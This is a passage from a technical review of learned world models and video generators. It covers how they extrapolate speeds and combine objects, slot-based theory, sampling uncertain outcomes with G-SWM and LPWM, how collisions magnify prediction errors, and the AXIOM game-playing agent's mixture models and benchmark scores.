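The models generate compressed video, so compression might have lost the unfamiliar speeds. Kang and colleagues checked this with Stable Video Diffusion, an open model already trained on internet video. Compressing and restoring out-of-range videos gave an error of only 0.011, so compression preserved the speeds. But after further training on the simulated balls, the full model had an out-of-range error of 0.908, worse than the models trained from scratch.

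Stable Video Diffusion is old, and current generators train on footage that covers far more everyday speeds and sizes. They therefore need to extrapolate less often, but this doesn't show that they can extrapolate. Esmati and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by Huberman and colleagues in which video models also failed to extrapolate basic mechanics.

A model can learn to predict motion at speeds absent from training if the gap in the training speeds is narrow. When Kang and colleagues removed a narrow band from the middle of the range, the model still predicted most of the missing speeds correctly. When they trained only on speeds of 1.0–1.25 and 3.75–4.0, the predicted speeds of balls in between drifted towards one of those two ranges. In collisions, the model predicted new pairs of speeds well if the training pairs surrounded them, and badly if the new pairs lay outside the training pairs.

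None of these balls went behind anything. But if a generator changes a ball's speed in open view, after being shown how fast it was moving, there is little reason to trust that generator to track an unusually fast ball behind a screen.

### Copying the nearest training case

Kang and colleagues think their models handle unfamiliar scenes by imitating similar training videos. They trained one model on balls moving right at 2.5 to 4 units per second, then showed it slower balls. In the videos it generated, the balls sped up towards the trained range. A ball that should have covered 2.9 units in the 29 generated frames would cover more than seven if it moved at the slowest trained speed.

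Kang and colleagues then added mirror images of the training videos, so that balls also moved left. In the model's output, some slow balls that started out moving right now turned around. The researchers suggest that the model matched these balls to a leftward training video as the closest case. But a ball moving right at 1 unit per second is closer in velocity to a training ball moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. If the model copies the nearest training case, the match must depend on something other than velocity alone, or be only approximate.

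Another experiment shows that the model keeps an object's colour and changes its shape when no training video combines the two. Suppose every training video shows either a red ball or a blue square, and the test begins with three frames of a red square. Immediately after those frames, the model turns the square into a red ball. It likewise turns a blue ball into a blue square. If the model had learned that objects keep their colour and shape, which was true in every training video, it would have continued with the object it was given. Kang and colleagues ran 1,400 such tests and found no exceptions.

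Kang and colleagues compared colour, size, velocity and shape two at a time in this way. Colour took priority over size, size over velocity, and velocity over shape. For instance, a model trained on small red balls and large blue balls changed a ball's size to match its colour in all 202 tests. They suggest that shape's low priority may help explain why video generators often fail to preserve it.

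The ranking stayed the same with a different compression network. But these tests used sharply separated values and showed the model only two of the four possible combinations. When size and speed varied continuously, the model usually preserved both, with a slight preference for size at the extremes. The ranking therefore shows which property the model tends to preserve when two conflict, but not how often such conflicts will arise for a generator trained on varied footage.

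### New combinations of familiar parts

The same kind of model did much better on new combinations once it had trained on enough others. Kang and colleagues used a simulator with eight kinds of object, including balls, bars and jars, that fall and hit each other. Every scene contains a red ball and four of the eight kinds, which gives 70 possible selections. They kept ten selections for testing and asked ten people whether the generated videos looked physically plausible. These are the shares that people judged implausible, for their largest model:

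| Selections in training | Training videos | Familiar selections | New selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

With 60 selections, a smaller model produced implausible videos for 24% of the new selections, so model size also helped. The number of videos rose with the number of selections, so this experiment can't separate their effects.

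*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) separates the effect of more combinations from that of more images, using still images of four shapes in eight colours. Training on more of the 32 combinations raised accuracy on the rest, even with the total number of images held fixed, while adding images of the same combinations did not. After training on 75% of the combinations, the model got both colour and shape right for every combination it had not seen. The red square's change into a ball may therefore reflect the small number of combinations in the training videos more than a fixed limit of diffusion models.

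Video generators can also combine familiar events. Kang and colleagues trained a model on videos in which only a square moved and others in which only a ball moved and bounced off a wall. The model correctly generated both moving at once. Another model, trained on videos of balls colliding and separate videos of a ball bouncing off a wall, could generate a collision followed by a bounce.

Longer or more realistic chains of events remain difficult. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark for current video models, finds that they generally do worse when a scene involves several physical laws than when it involves one. The models often fail to carry the position and speed that result from one event into the next. They also do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws.

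The order in which a model generates frames may also matter. *ViDecide* (2026) trained video models on Sokoban puzzles with up to three boxes, which a player pushes to marked places, and tested them on puzzles with four and five. It also trained them on FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots, and tested them on a larger board. Models that generated the whole video at once, as Kang and colleagues' did, solved almost none of the larger puzzles. Models that generated one frame after another solved 32–51%, and further training raised this to 38–74%. Some of the solutions were longer than any training video, so the models can't have copied them whole. But larger puzzles still consist of familiar moves, so this test is closer to one of new combinations than one of unfamiliar speeds.

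### A theorem about new combinations

Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) proved in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* that a slot-based model can handle every new combination of familiar objects if certain conditions hold. The theorem concerns still images. An image x comes from a function f of K objects,

x = f(z₁, …, z_K),

where zₖ contains all the properties of object k. An encoder ĝ turns the image into K slots, and a decoder f̂ turns the slots back into an image. The theorem assumes the following:

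1. Different scenes always produce different images, so the image determines the properties of every object. More exactly, f is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
2. At any moment, each pixel depends on at most one object. The pixels of a single object also share information, so the model can't divide it into two unrelated objects.
3. The training images cover every state of each object, but not necessarily every combination. The combinations they do cover form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two training scenes also belongs to the set.
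4. The decoder draws each slot separately and adds the drawings together, f̂(ẑ) = Σₖ φₖ(ẑₖ). On training images, each pixel it draws depends on at most one slot.
5. Training reduces two errors to zero. One is the usual reconstruction error, ‖f̂(ĝ(x)) − x‖². The other is a consistency error, ‖ĝ(f̂(z′)) − z′‖², where z′ mixes slots from different training images.

The conclusion is that each slot holds all the information about one object and none about any other, even in combinations that never appeared in training.

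Suppose two objects sit in separate columns and each can have any height from 0 to 10, but in the training images their heights never differ by more than 1. Those images cover only 19% of the possible pairs of heights, but they include every height of each object, so the decoder has learned to draw each object at every height. Because it adds the two drawings, it will also draw the other 81% of pairs correctly. The encoder could still misread an unfamiliar pair, so the consistency error makes the model draw new pairs and read their heights back from the images. The theorem does not cover an object at height 12, because no training image shows one.

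The proof builds on Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, showed that a model can separate objects without labels under similar conditions. Slots alone aren't enough for a model to generalise, however. Wiedemer and colleagues trained standard slot attention on images of two simple shapes and measured how well the slots predicted the shapes' true properties. R² was 0.99 on familiar combinations and 0.81 on new ones. Making the decoder additive, adding the consistency error and removing randomness from the encoder raised R² on new combinations to 0.94.

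Those images never contained overlapping objects, because occlusion breaks the theorem's assumptions. When a ball is partly behind a screen, a pixel at the screen's edge depends on the positions of both. When the ball is completely hidden, many positions produce the same image, so f has no inverse. An additive decoder also can't make the screen block the ball. Ordinary slot models handle occlusion with masks that compete for each pixel, but then how one slot is drawn depends on the others, which the theorem doesn't allow.

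Two touching balls can satisfy the theorem's assumptions in a still image, as long as they don't share pixels or cast shadows on each other. But after they collide, each ball's motion depends on the other's mass and speed. A predictor has to learn that dependence, which the theorem doesn't cover because it applies only to how the model represents and renders a scene.

### Whether object structure has to be built in

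The best argument for building object structure into a model is that it reduces what the model has to learn. In Kang and colleagues' falling-object scenes, six selections of objects were enough to include every pair of the eight kinds. A model like PLATO, which computes interactions one pair at a time, would in principle have been trained on every interaction it needed. The video generator was trained on the same pairs and still produced implausible videos for 67% of new selections. Kang and colleagues didn't test an object-based model, so whether one would have done better is unknown.

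Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* They held out 20% of the combinations of object properties, such as shape, size and material, and trained networks to answer questions about images. One version described each image with 256 vectors from DINOv2, and the other compressed these into seven slots. The results below are percentages of correct answers about the held-out combinations in CLEVRTex, one of their three sets of rendered images. "Small" and "large" refer to the network that answers the questions.

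| Combinations in training | DINOv2, small | Slots, small | DINOv2, large | Slots, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Slots helped most when the answering network was small, and they also did better than the unstructured version when there were fewer training images. With a large network and varied training data, the unstructured version did better but needed more computation. When the training data contained few combinations, large networks did about equally well with either version. Even a network that received the true properties of every object struggled to reach 80% in that case, so part of the difficulty is answering questions about new combinations, however the image is represented. Variety mattered more than quantity for both versions, and about 16,000 images from the most varied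 set were usually as useful as 40,000 from the next most varied.

Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, tested simulated robots. A slot model called SAVi supplied the visual input for one robot, and R3M, which describes the whole image with a single vector, did so for another. In a task that involved pushing a red cube to a target, the success rates were:

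| Change from training | SAVi | R3M |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 88% |
| New colours of irrelevant objects | 55% | 26% |
| New background colours | 60% | 70% |
| New sizes of irrelevant objects | 56% | 76% |

The slots kept irrelevant objects in new colours from disrupting the robot much, presumably because the cube had its own slot. Chapin and colleagues conclude that the slot model was consistently more robust, but with new sizes it lost 13 points and R3M lost 12. In a second task, lifting the cube to a set position, SAVi succeeded 56% of the time and R3M never did. Unlike R3M, SAVi had the advantage of having trained on images from these tasks. It was also a much smaller model.

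The main argument for unstructured models is that they can perform well when data are plentiful. Kapl and colleagues' larger networks made up for the lack of slots, and Kang and colleagues' generator reduced its failures on new selections from 67% to 10% without any built-in notion of an object. Unstructured models also don't have to divide a real scene into objects, a step at which slot models often fail. Failure at this step is the main reason iSEE did worse with a moving camera.

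Built-in object structure therefore seems to save data and computation when learning new combinations, but doesn't seem to be required. It is probably less likely to help with unfamiliar speeds. PLATO's shared weights let it apply what it learned from one ball to another, but if every ball in training moved at between 1 and 4 units per second, its motion-prediction network has been trained on no more examples of a ball moving at 6 than an unstructured model has.

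## Prediction under chance and collision

Even with the correct speeds and rules of motion, a model may be unable to predict where a ball will go. The frames may be consistent with several outcomes, or a collision can magnify an error that was too small to notice. In these cases a single predicted position is a poor answer, and how the model fails depends largely on the loss function it was trained to minimize.

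### Why squared error favours the average

A ball rolls behind a screen and hits a peg that the camera can't see. Half the time it comes out 20 cm to the left of the middle, and half the time 20 cm to the right. Let y be its true position, either −20 or +20, and let a be the model's prediction. The expected squared error is

E(y − a)² = Var(y) + (E[y] − a)²

The first term is the variance of the outcome, which is 400 here and doesn't depend on a. The second term is zero only when a is the mean, which is the middle of the screen.

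| Prediction | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middle | 400 | 20 |
| Always the left | 800 | 20 |
| Left or right at random, with the correct odds | 800 | 20 |

Under squared error, a model that predicts the ball's average position, where the ball never appears, has half the expected error of one that simulates the scene correctly by sampling an outcome. This holds for any distribution, because the expected squared error is the variance when predicting the mean and twice the variance when sampling from the correct distribution. When left and right are equally likely, predicting the average, always predicting one side, and sampling all have the same expected absolute error. If the ball goes left 60% of the time and the two positions are 40 units apart, always predicting left has an expected absolute error of 16, while sampling with the correct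 odds has 19.2. Absolute error, which V-JEPA 2 uses in training, therefore favors always predicting the more likely outcome.

The effect of averaging depends on what the model predicts. A network that outputs a position puts the ball in the middle, while one that outputs pixels averages the colour of each pixel and so draws two half-transparent balls, one on each side. If the ball could be in any of fifty places, each gets a fiftieth of its colour and the ball fades into a smear. In a rollout, that smear becomes the input for the next step, although the network was not trained on such frames.

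Averaged predictions also mislead a planner. Suppose a robot has to catch the ball in a net 20 cm wide. The averaged prediction puts the ball in the middle, so the robot would place the net there and miss every time, whereas at either exit it would catch half the balls. The same prediction makes the left exit look like a safe place for a glass, though the ball will hit the glass half the time. To choose well, the planner needs both possible outcomes and their probabilities.

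### Two-stage sampling in G-SWM

A model with a random output can still predict this ball badly. If the output is a single Gaussian, the best fit is centred in the middle with a standard deviation of 20 cm, which puts 38% of the probability within 10 cm of the middle, where the ball never goes. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generative Imagination in Object-Centric World Models*, point out that such a model can represent variation in how far an object turns left, but not a choice between turning left and turning right.

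Their own model, G-SWM, is now mainly of historical interest. It draws each object's future in two stages:

p(position, state | past) = p(position | state) · p(state | past)

The state is a vector drawn from a Gaussian, and a network computes the position from it. The network can map negative values to "left" and positive values to "right", so a state distribution with one peak can produce a position distribution with two. During training, a network with access to the current frame could get the position from the frame without using the state. Lin and colleagues prevented this by making the position depend on the state during training too.

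One test of G-SWM uses a ball that moves down the middle of the picture and then turns at random towards one of the bottom corners. In 100 sampled paths, the full model reproduced both turns fairly cleanly. Two earlier models and a version of G-SWM without the state vector did not. In a maze where agents choose a corridor at random at each junction, removing the state vector also made more agents leave the corridors. These results show that G-SWM can produce both of the ball's turns, but not that it produces them in the right proportions.

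### Particles and latent actions

Daniel, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Particle World Models*, brought this approach to real video. Their model, LPWM, learns from unlabelled clips and describes each frame with a set of particles. The encoder divides the frame into a grid of 64 or 256 patches and assigns one particle to each. A particle has five attributes:

- position (two numbers)
- height and width (two numbers)
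- depth (one number), which determines what covers what in the picture but need not match real distance
- transparency (one number), where zero means that the particle is unused
- appearance (four or more numbers, depending on the dataset)

One more particle describes the background. The decoder draws each particle in use as a small image at the particle's position and layers the images by depth. A penalty on the transparency values keeps most particles unused, so the others have to cover more of the scene and tend to end up on objects.

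Each particle also has a latent action, seven numbers that stand for whatever caused it to change between one frame and the next. Two networks estimate it. The inverse model receives the next frame as well as the past, so it can work out what happened. The policy receives only the past, so it can give only a distribution over what might happen. Training works as follows:

1. The encoder turns each frame into particles.
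2. The inverse model infers a latent action for each particle from the change between frames.
3. A dynamics network predicts the next particles from the earlier ones and these latent actions.
4. The policy predicts the same latent actions without the next frame.

At prediction time there is no next frame, so the program samples latent actions from the policy and passes them to the dynamics network. Sampling again from the same start gives a different future.

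For every frame after the first, the loss is

Lₜ = R(xₜ, x̂ₜ) + β KL(encoder's zₜ ‖ predicted zₜ) + β KL(inverse model's cₜ ‖ policy's cₜ)

where z stands for the particles, c for the latent actions and β for a fixed weight. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. R is the squared pixel error, plus a comparison of image features for real video. The picture x̂ₜ comes from the encoder's particles for that same frame, not from a forecast, so the squared error in R doesn't push forecasts towards an average. The first frame has no past, so training compares its particles with fixed distributions instead.

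In the peg example, the inverse model receives the frame in which the ball comes out on the left and encodes "left" in the ball's latent action. The dynamics network can then predict a single position for the ball. The last term penalizes any information in the latent actions that the policy couldn't have predicted. Without it, the inverse model could copy the whole next frame into the latent actions, and the policy would learn nothing useful. Left or right is one bit, so the penalty averages at least ln 2, about 0.69, however good the policy becomes.

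Each particle in LPWM can move only within a region around its own patch, and when an object crosses the boundary, a neighbouring particle takes over its appearance. Daniel and colleagues chose this design so that the model wouldn't have to match particles between frames, because matching fails when objects move far or new ones appear. But it also means a particle doesn't identify an object the way a slot in iSEE does. The particle term in the loss counts only visible particles, so a fully hidden object presumably has no direct effect on that term until it reappears.

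### What LPWM's scores measure

Daniel and colleagues compared LPWM with a patch baseline that has the same architecture and a separate latent action for each patch, but no explicit positions, sizes or depths. They also compared it with PlaySlot, a 2025 slot model that uses one latent action for the whole scene. Lower scores are better throughout the table. Frame difference (LPIPS) compares each generated frame with the true one. Video-set distance (FVD) compares the statistics of many generated videos with those of real ones.

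| | LPWM | Patch baseline | PlaySlot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame difference, Sketchy (robot arm) | 0.070 | 0.113 | 0.275 |
| Frame difference, BAIR (robot arm) | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.483 |
| Frame difference, Mario (video game) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.314 |
| Video-set distance, Sketchy | 85.5 | 140.1 | – |
| Video-set distance, BAIR | 163.9 | 164.4 | – |
| Video-set distance, Mario | 196.0 | 277.4 | – |

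LPWM clearly outperforms the patch baseline on Sketchy and Mario, but the two perform almost equally on BAIR. They also score about the same on PHYRE, a set of simulated physics puzzles with no random motion, with 0.048 for LPWM and 0.047 for the baseline. The comparison with PlaySlot is harder to interpret because PlaySlot's slots come from a separate training stage that sometimes put several objects in one slot.

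For the frame-difference scores, LPWM generated videos using latent actions that the inverse model had inferred from the true future. The scores therefore measure how well seven numbers per particle can describe a change that has already happened, not how well LPWM forecasts. Only the video-set distance tests futures sampled from the policy.

Daniel and colleagues conclude that each particle needs its own latent action, which holds for describing a known change but not for sampling a new one. On Sketchy, after a short training run, they replaced the separate latent actions with their average, shared by the whole scene. The frame difference worsened from 0.072 to 0.087, but the video-set distance improved from 120 to 101, possibly because the original policy draws each particle's latent action separately. If several particles cover one robot gripper that could move either way, the policy may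 draw "left" for some and "right" for others, and the dynamics network then has to reconcile them. A second way of sharing latent actions did much worse, but its four scores are identical to those of an unrelated variant, probably because of a copying error.

Video-set distance is also a weak test of whether the predicted probabilities are right. Suppose a ramp sends the ball left in half the scenes and right in the other half. A model that ignores the ramp and picks a side at random will produce about the same mix of videos as the real one, although its probabilities are wrong in every scene. This error would show up if we scored the probability the model gave to the side the ball took, as a tracking benchmark could do for hidden positions.

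Daniel and colleagues also report that LPWM preserves object permanence throughout its generated videos, but they support this only with example rollouts. They didn't hide objects for known lengths of time, score where the model placed them, or include a control in which the object had left for good. The model needs footage with little camera movement and recurring kinds of scenes, such as robot work or video games, so it isn't yet suitable for general video.

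### Turning latent actions into robot actions

If latent actions capture what causes change, a small network should be able to translate them into real commands. Daniel and colleagues froze a trained LPWM, used its inverse model to infer latent actions from robot videos, and trained a small network to map these to the recorded actions. LPWM then generates a rollout towards a goal image, and the small network converts the rollout into commands.

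In PandaPush, a simulated arm pushes cubes to target positions. LPWM succeeded in 93% of trials with one cube, 74% with two and 62% with three. The best specialised method, EC Diffuser, reached 95%, 92% and 89%, but it used a separate policy for each number of cubes, whereas one LPWM handled all three. In OGBench-Scene, which involves drawers, windows and buttons, LPWM's success rates on the five tasks were 100%, 6%, 89%, 3% and 0%. LPWM averaged 40%, below the 49% of HIQL, the best of the other methods.

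The small network performed worse when it received the policy's latent actions directly than when the inverse model inferred them again from the finished rollout. Daniel and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the two distributions of latent actions or extra noise in the policy. Either explanation is a reason not to assume that the probabilities of the sampled futures match those of the real world.

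### Adding up the effects of other objects

Many object-based models handle collisions by message passing. To update object i, the model computes the effect of every other object on it and adds up the results:

sᵢ(t+1) = f(sᵢ(t), Σⱼ g(sᵢ(t), sⱼ(t))), summed over all objects j other than i

Here sᵢ is the state of object i, g computes the effect of one object on another, and f combines the sum of these effects with the object's own motion. Both f and g are learned networks shared across all objects, as in PLATO, so what the model learns from two balls colliding carries over to a table with ten balls.

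G-SWM uses a variant in which the weights on the effects add up to one, so the total is an average. Real forces sum, so two balls pressing equally on a third from the same side push it twice as hard as one ball would. A plain sum of the effects preserves this doubling, but the average of two equal effects is the same as one of them.

Even so, modelling interactions helped G-SWM a great deal. On videos of three bouncing balls, its position error over the first ten predicted steps totalled 0.24, compared with 1.00 for SCALOR, an earlier model with no interaction term. In SCALOR's rollouts, colliding balls often slowed down and stopped. Collisions were still harder for G-SWM to predict than motion without them, as its error was 0.07 when the balls passed through one another instead of bouncing.

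Most objects in a scene don't affect one another at any given moment, so some models learn which pairs interact. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one called FIOC-WM, with the update

dᵢ(t+1) = f_self(dᵢ, cᵢ, a, ε) + Σⱼ f_inter(dᵢ, dⱼ, cⱼ, δ), summed only over objects now interacting with i

where d holds changing properties such as position, c holds constant ones such as mass, a is the agent's action, and ε and δ are random noise. On simulated household tasks, the agent succeeded 81% of the time. When the model instead treated every pair as interacting at every step, success fell to 63%. The agent also uses the learned interactions to choose its subgoals, so the drop isn't purely a matter of worse prediction. The interaction model generalises mainly to kinds of object that it met in training.

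*Causal-JEPA* (2026) instead changes the training task by hiding the latent states of whole objects and having the model fill them in from the rest. If it hides a struck ball, for example, the other ball's rebound can help the model infer where the struck one went. This resembles V-JEPA's masking, but the model can't succeed by copying the table around the ball.

Chance and interaction are harder to model together than separately. If two equal balls meet head-on and one glances off to the left, the other has to go right. A model that samples each ball's future independently will sometimes predict that both go left. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists probabilistic models of interacting objects as an open problem.

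### How collisions magnify errors

A small error in predicting a ball's motion grows slowly while the ball rolls freely, but a collision multiplies it. If the model's speed estimate is off by 1 mm/s, the predicted position of a freely rolling ball is off by another millimetre after each second.

Suppose a ball of radius r hits a stationary ball almost head-on, but passes a small distance δ to one side of its predicted path. If the balls are smooth, the struck ball leaves along the line joining their centres. The centres are 2r apart at contact, so the sideways error turns this line by an angle of about δ/2r. After the struck ball has travelled a distance L, its own sideways error is

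δ′ ≈ L · δ / 2r

If balls of radius 3 cm travel 60 cm between hits, each collision multiplies the error by 60/6, or ten. An error of 1 mm becomes 1 cm after one collision and 10 cm after two. That is more than the 6 cm width of a ball, so a predicted third collision may not happen.

Measuring the first ball's path more precisely helps surprisingly little. To keep the error within 1 cm, a model would have to measure that path to within 1 mm for one collision, 0.01 mm for three and 0.0001 mm for five. The last figure is smaller than the wavelength of visible light. If a picture 128 pixels wide shows a metre of table, each pixel covers about 8 mm. A model can locate a ball more precisely than that by combining pixels and frames, but each further collision still requires ten times the precision.

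Contact can shrink prediction errors as well as amplify them. For example, balls dropped into a bowl from slightly different places all come to rest at the bottom. Errors grow most when objects are round, travel far between collisions and meet little friction.

### Measured failures at contact

Learned models have trouble with contact well before this limit matters. V-JEPA, for example, showed no significant advantage over untrained networks on the collision videos in GRASP. Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues found a similar weakness in a particle model related to LPWM (*When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, 2025). They recorded an object's latent state around 39 moments when a simulated robot arm touched it. The object's encoded position, size and appearance began to shift up to ten frames before contact, when only the arm was moving. An agent trained on these latent states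 learned to reach the object but struggled to grasp and lift it.

The problem did not show in the model's predicted frames, which were about as accurate as those of DreamerV3. DreamerV3 describes the whole scene with one latent state, and the agent using it performed better. Ferraro and colleagues suspect that the shifts caused the poor control, but they haven't tested this by removing the shifts.

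Average position error can also hide contact failures. *RiCo* (Ouyang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on exact object states from a simulator, not on video. The model represents each object by points on its surface and computes effects only between points close together. After 100 frames of scenes with several colliding objects, its position error was 11 cm, compared with 16 cm for the best earlier method. Removing the information about which side of a nearby surface each point was on changed the position error only moderately, but increased the average depth by which objects wrongly sank into one another from 2.2 to 7.9 mm.

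They also ran the model on scenes with 270 objects, although it had trained on scenes with only three to ten. For spheres, the position error was 3 cm after 120 steps, 24 cm after 240 and 71 cm after 360. Most of the collisions came late in these scenes. The position error grew about 25-fold as the time tripled, whereas a constant error in acceleration would make it grow only ninefold.

Errors also build up in video models for robots. *DreamFAR* (2026) notes that rollouts of even tens of seconds often end in catastrophic error. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces such failures to small mistakes in factors such as velocity, the timing of contact and hidden objects.

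### Which errors better learning could remove

The formula for squared error also separates what a model could learn from what it couldn't. For a prediction ŷ based on the available frames,

E(y − ŷ)² = Var(y | frames) + E(ŷ − E[y | frames])²

The first term is the same for every model that receives those frames. It covers both true chance and everything that the frames don't show precisely enough. Better learning can reduce only the second. (A model that samples correctly has a large second term on purpose, so this split suits models that give a single best estimate.)

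Part of the second term comes from a mismatch between training and use. During training, a model usually predicts each step from true earlier states, but in a rollout it predicts from its own imperfect predictions. *FeelWorld* (2026), which combines vision and touch for robots, reduces this mismatch by training on multi-step rollouts and adding noise to the inputs. DreamFAR stores frames from when contact begins or ends and retrieves them later, which reduces the visual error that builds up over long rollouts. Neither method can recover a detail that the camera never recorded.

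A test on a real billiard table gives a rough idea of how large the two parts are. Ouyang and colleagues used a camera to estimate the starting positions of balls with a radius of 33.5 mm, then predicted their motion with RiCo and with an ordinary physics engine, whose rules are written by hand.

| Frames predicted | Learned model | Physics engine |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 139 mm | 65 mm |
| 75 | 215 mm | 148 mm |
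| 100 | 272 mm | 183 mm |

The gap between the columns shows that a better motion model could outperform RiCo. But the engine was also off by nearly three ball widths after 100 frames. Ouyang and colleagues name the camera's imprecise positions as a major source of error. The engine's error isn't an exact lower limit on prediction error, because its settings for friction and bounce may also have been wrong, and the test covered only five sessions. Researchers could estimate the limit more directly by running an accurate simulator many times from starting positions that fit the frames equally well and measuring how far the results spread.

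If the camera records the balls after every collision, a model can correct its estimate before the next collision magnifies the error. Planners can use this by predicting a short way ahead, acting and looking again. The model cannot make these corrections while the balls are behind a screen. If two balls collide there, its belief state should spread over many positions until one ball emerges. A model that gives one precise position is overconfident, even if it has learned the physics perfectly.

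There is little direct evidence on how well learned models predict hidden collisions. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, three red balls moved in front of three blue ones, and balls of the same colour bounced off one another, so some blue balls must have collided at least partly out of sight. G-SWM's total error over ten steps was 0.21, slightly lower than in a test with only three balls. But that figure averages over visible and hidden balls, so it doesn't show how well the model predicted the hidden collisions.

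## Agents that act on learned object models

Many world models exist to help an agent choose actions, so one way to test a model, besides probing its internal state, is to measure how well the agent performs. But if a robot reliably fetches objects from behind other objects, that doesn't by itself show that its model tracks hidden objects well, because the robot's success also depends on its goals, its planner and how often it looks. Some tasks don't require the ability they appear to test.

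### From success to a model

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it comes close enough to the best possible performance on a sufficiently diverse set of assigned goals, such as steering the environment into a particular state. An observer can then reconstruct an approximate model from the agent's choices.

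The proof assumes that the agent observes the complete state of its environment, which rules out hidden objects. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part or that involve chance, and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough.

An agent that has only one task, rather than a range of goals, may not need to track hidden objects. For example, a robot that only fetches a ball from under a stationary cup can succeed by returning to where the ball vanished.

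*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes object-permanence tests in a simulated environment called Animal-AI. To check their method, the researchers built 30 artificial agents. Some were "fraudsters", which lacked object permanence but could behave as if they had it. Others had object permanence but also an "Achilles heel", a weakness in some other ability. A fraudster may pass a test that an agent with an Achilles heel fails, so a single score isn't enough to determine whether an agent has object permanence.

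### AXIOM's four mixture models

The game-playing agent in *AXIOM* contains no neural network, and most of its internal numbers have a plain meaning, which makes it easier to see why it succeeds. Its world model consists of four mixture models, each of which describes data as coming from several components, such as bell curves.

The first groups pixels into objects. It treats a pixel as five numbers, three for colour and two for position, and each slot as a bell curve over those numbers. The curve's centre is the object's colour and position, and its spread reflects the object's width and height. AXIOM shares out each pixel n among the slots k according to how well they explain it:

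rₙₖ ∝ πₖ · N(yₙ | position and colour of k, size and colour spread of k)

Here yₙ is the pixel, N is the bell curve and πₖ is the share of pixels that slot k tends to explain. Each slot also stores its object's velocity and a counter of how long the slot has had no pixels.

The second model sorts the slots into types, using only colour, width and height. The third is a library of simple motions that all objects share. Motion l predicts an object's next state from its last one:

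xₜ = Dₗ xₜ₋₁ + bₗ

One entry might describe a ball in free flight and another a paddle moving left. Curved or bouncing paths come from switching between entries.

The fourth model chooses the entry. Each of its components describes a kind of situation: the object's type, position and velocity, the type and relative position of the nearest object, the player's action, the reward and the motion that followed. AXIOM compares the present situation with all of these components and combines their predictions:

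P(motion l) = Σₘ ρₘ aₘₗ

where ρₘ measures how well component m fits and aₘₗ is the probability of motion l in that kind of situation. It predicts the reward in the same way. When a ball is just above the paddle, the best-fitting components come from earlier bounces, so they predict upward motion. Only the nearest object counts, which would be a poor approximation if two objects struck a third at once.

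To plan, AXIOM tries out 512 action sequences of 32 steps each in this model. It scores each sequence by adding the expected reward to the amount the agent should learn about the game, then takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence.

### How types appear and situations merge

The designers don't specify which object types a game contains. For each new observation y, AXIOM computes its expected log-probability ℓ under every existing component and adds a new component if

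largest ℓ < log p₀(y) + log α

The term p₀(y) is the probability of the observation under an empty component, and α sets how readily the model grows. In the game Explode, the player moves a bucket to catch bombs from a bomber overhead. The rule produced one type each for the player, the bomber and the bombs.

The same rule adds slots, motions and situations, up to fixed limits of 32 slots, 32 types, 500 motions and 5,000 situations. Every 500 frames, AXIOM tests up to 2,000 pairs of situations and merges a pair if doing so doesn't make its predictions of reward and motion worse. Merging can turn a long list of single events, such as a ball reaching the bottom edge at one spot and the player losing a point, into a general prediction that the player loses a point wherever the ball reaches that edge. Without merging, AXIOM's total reward fell from 190 to 45 in the game Gold and from 206 to 48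 in Hunt, two games in which the player moves freely in two dimensions.

The AXIOM paper acknowledges that the model's designers engineered its "core priors". AXIOM learns the particular object types from data, but its designers built in the assumptions that a scene consists of compact objects, that colour and size determine an object's type, and that objects interact with their nearest neighbour.

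### Ten games in 10,000 steps

The table compares AXIOM with two agents that use neural networks to learn from pixels. BBF has no world model and learns which actions lead to reward, while DreamerV3 uses the whole-scene model described earlier. Each agent played for 10,000 steps, and the scores are average total reward over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
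| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM learned much faster on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. On Cross and Drive, its average is lower than those of both rivals, DreamerV3 and BBF, although its designers write that it matched or beat both in every game. The gaps to DreamerV3 on Cross and to BBF on Drive are larger than variation between runs would normally produce.

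AXIOM's advantage is partly that it learns faster. On Hunt, BBF scored about as well after 100,000 steps as AXIOM had after 10,000, though on Gold both other agents levelled off below AXIOM. The games also suit AXIOM's assumptions, because the same team designed them with single-colour shapes to make the objects easy to find.

In the game Cross, an agent's score can be a poor measure of its model. The player earns a point for crossing a busy road and loses one for each collision. AXIOM scored −68 with a bonus for learning, which sent it into the cars because collisions were still informative. The low score therefore came from AXIOM's objective as well as its predictions. Without the bonus, AXIOM scored −7, the best result on this game, because it stopped trying to cross after its first few collisions. A version without merging learned to cross the road but scored −34.

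### Why new colours do more harm than new shapes

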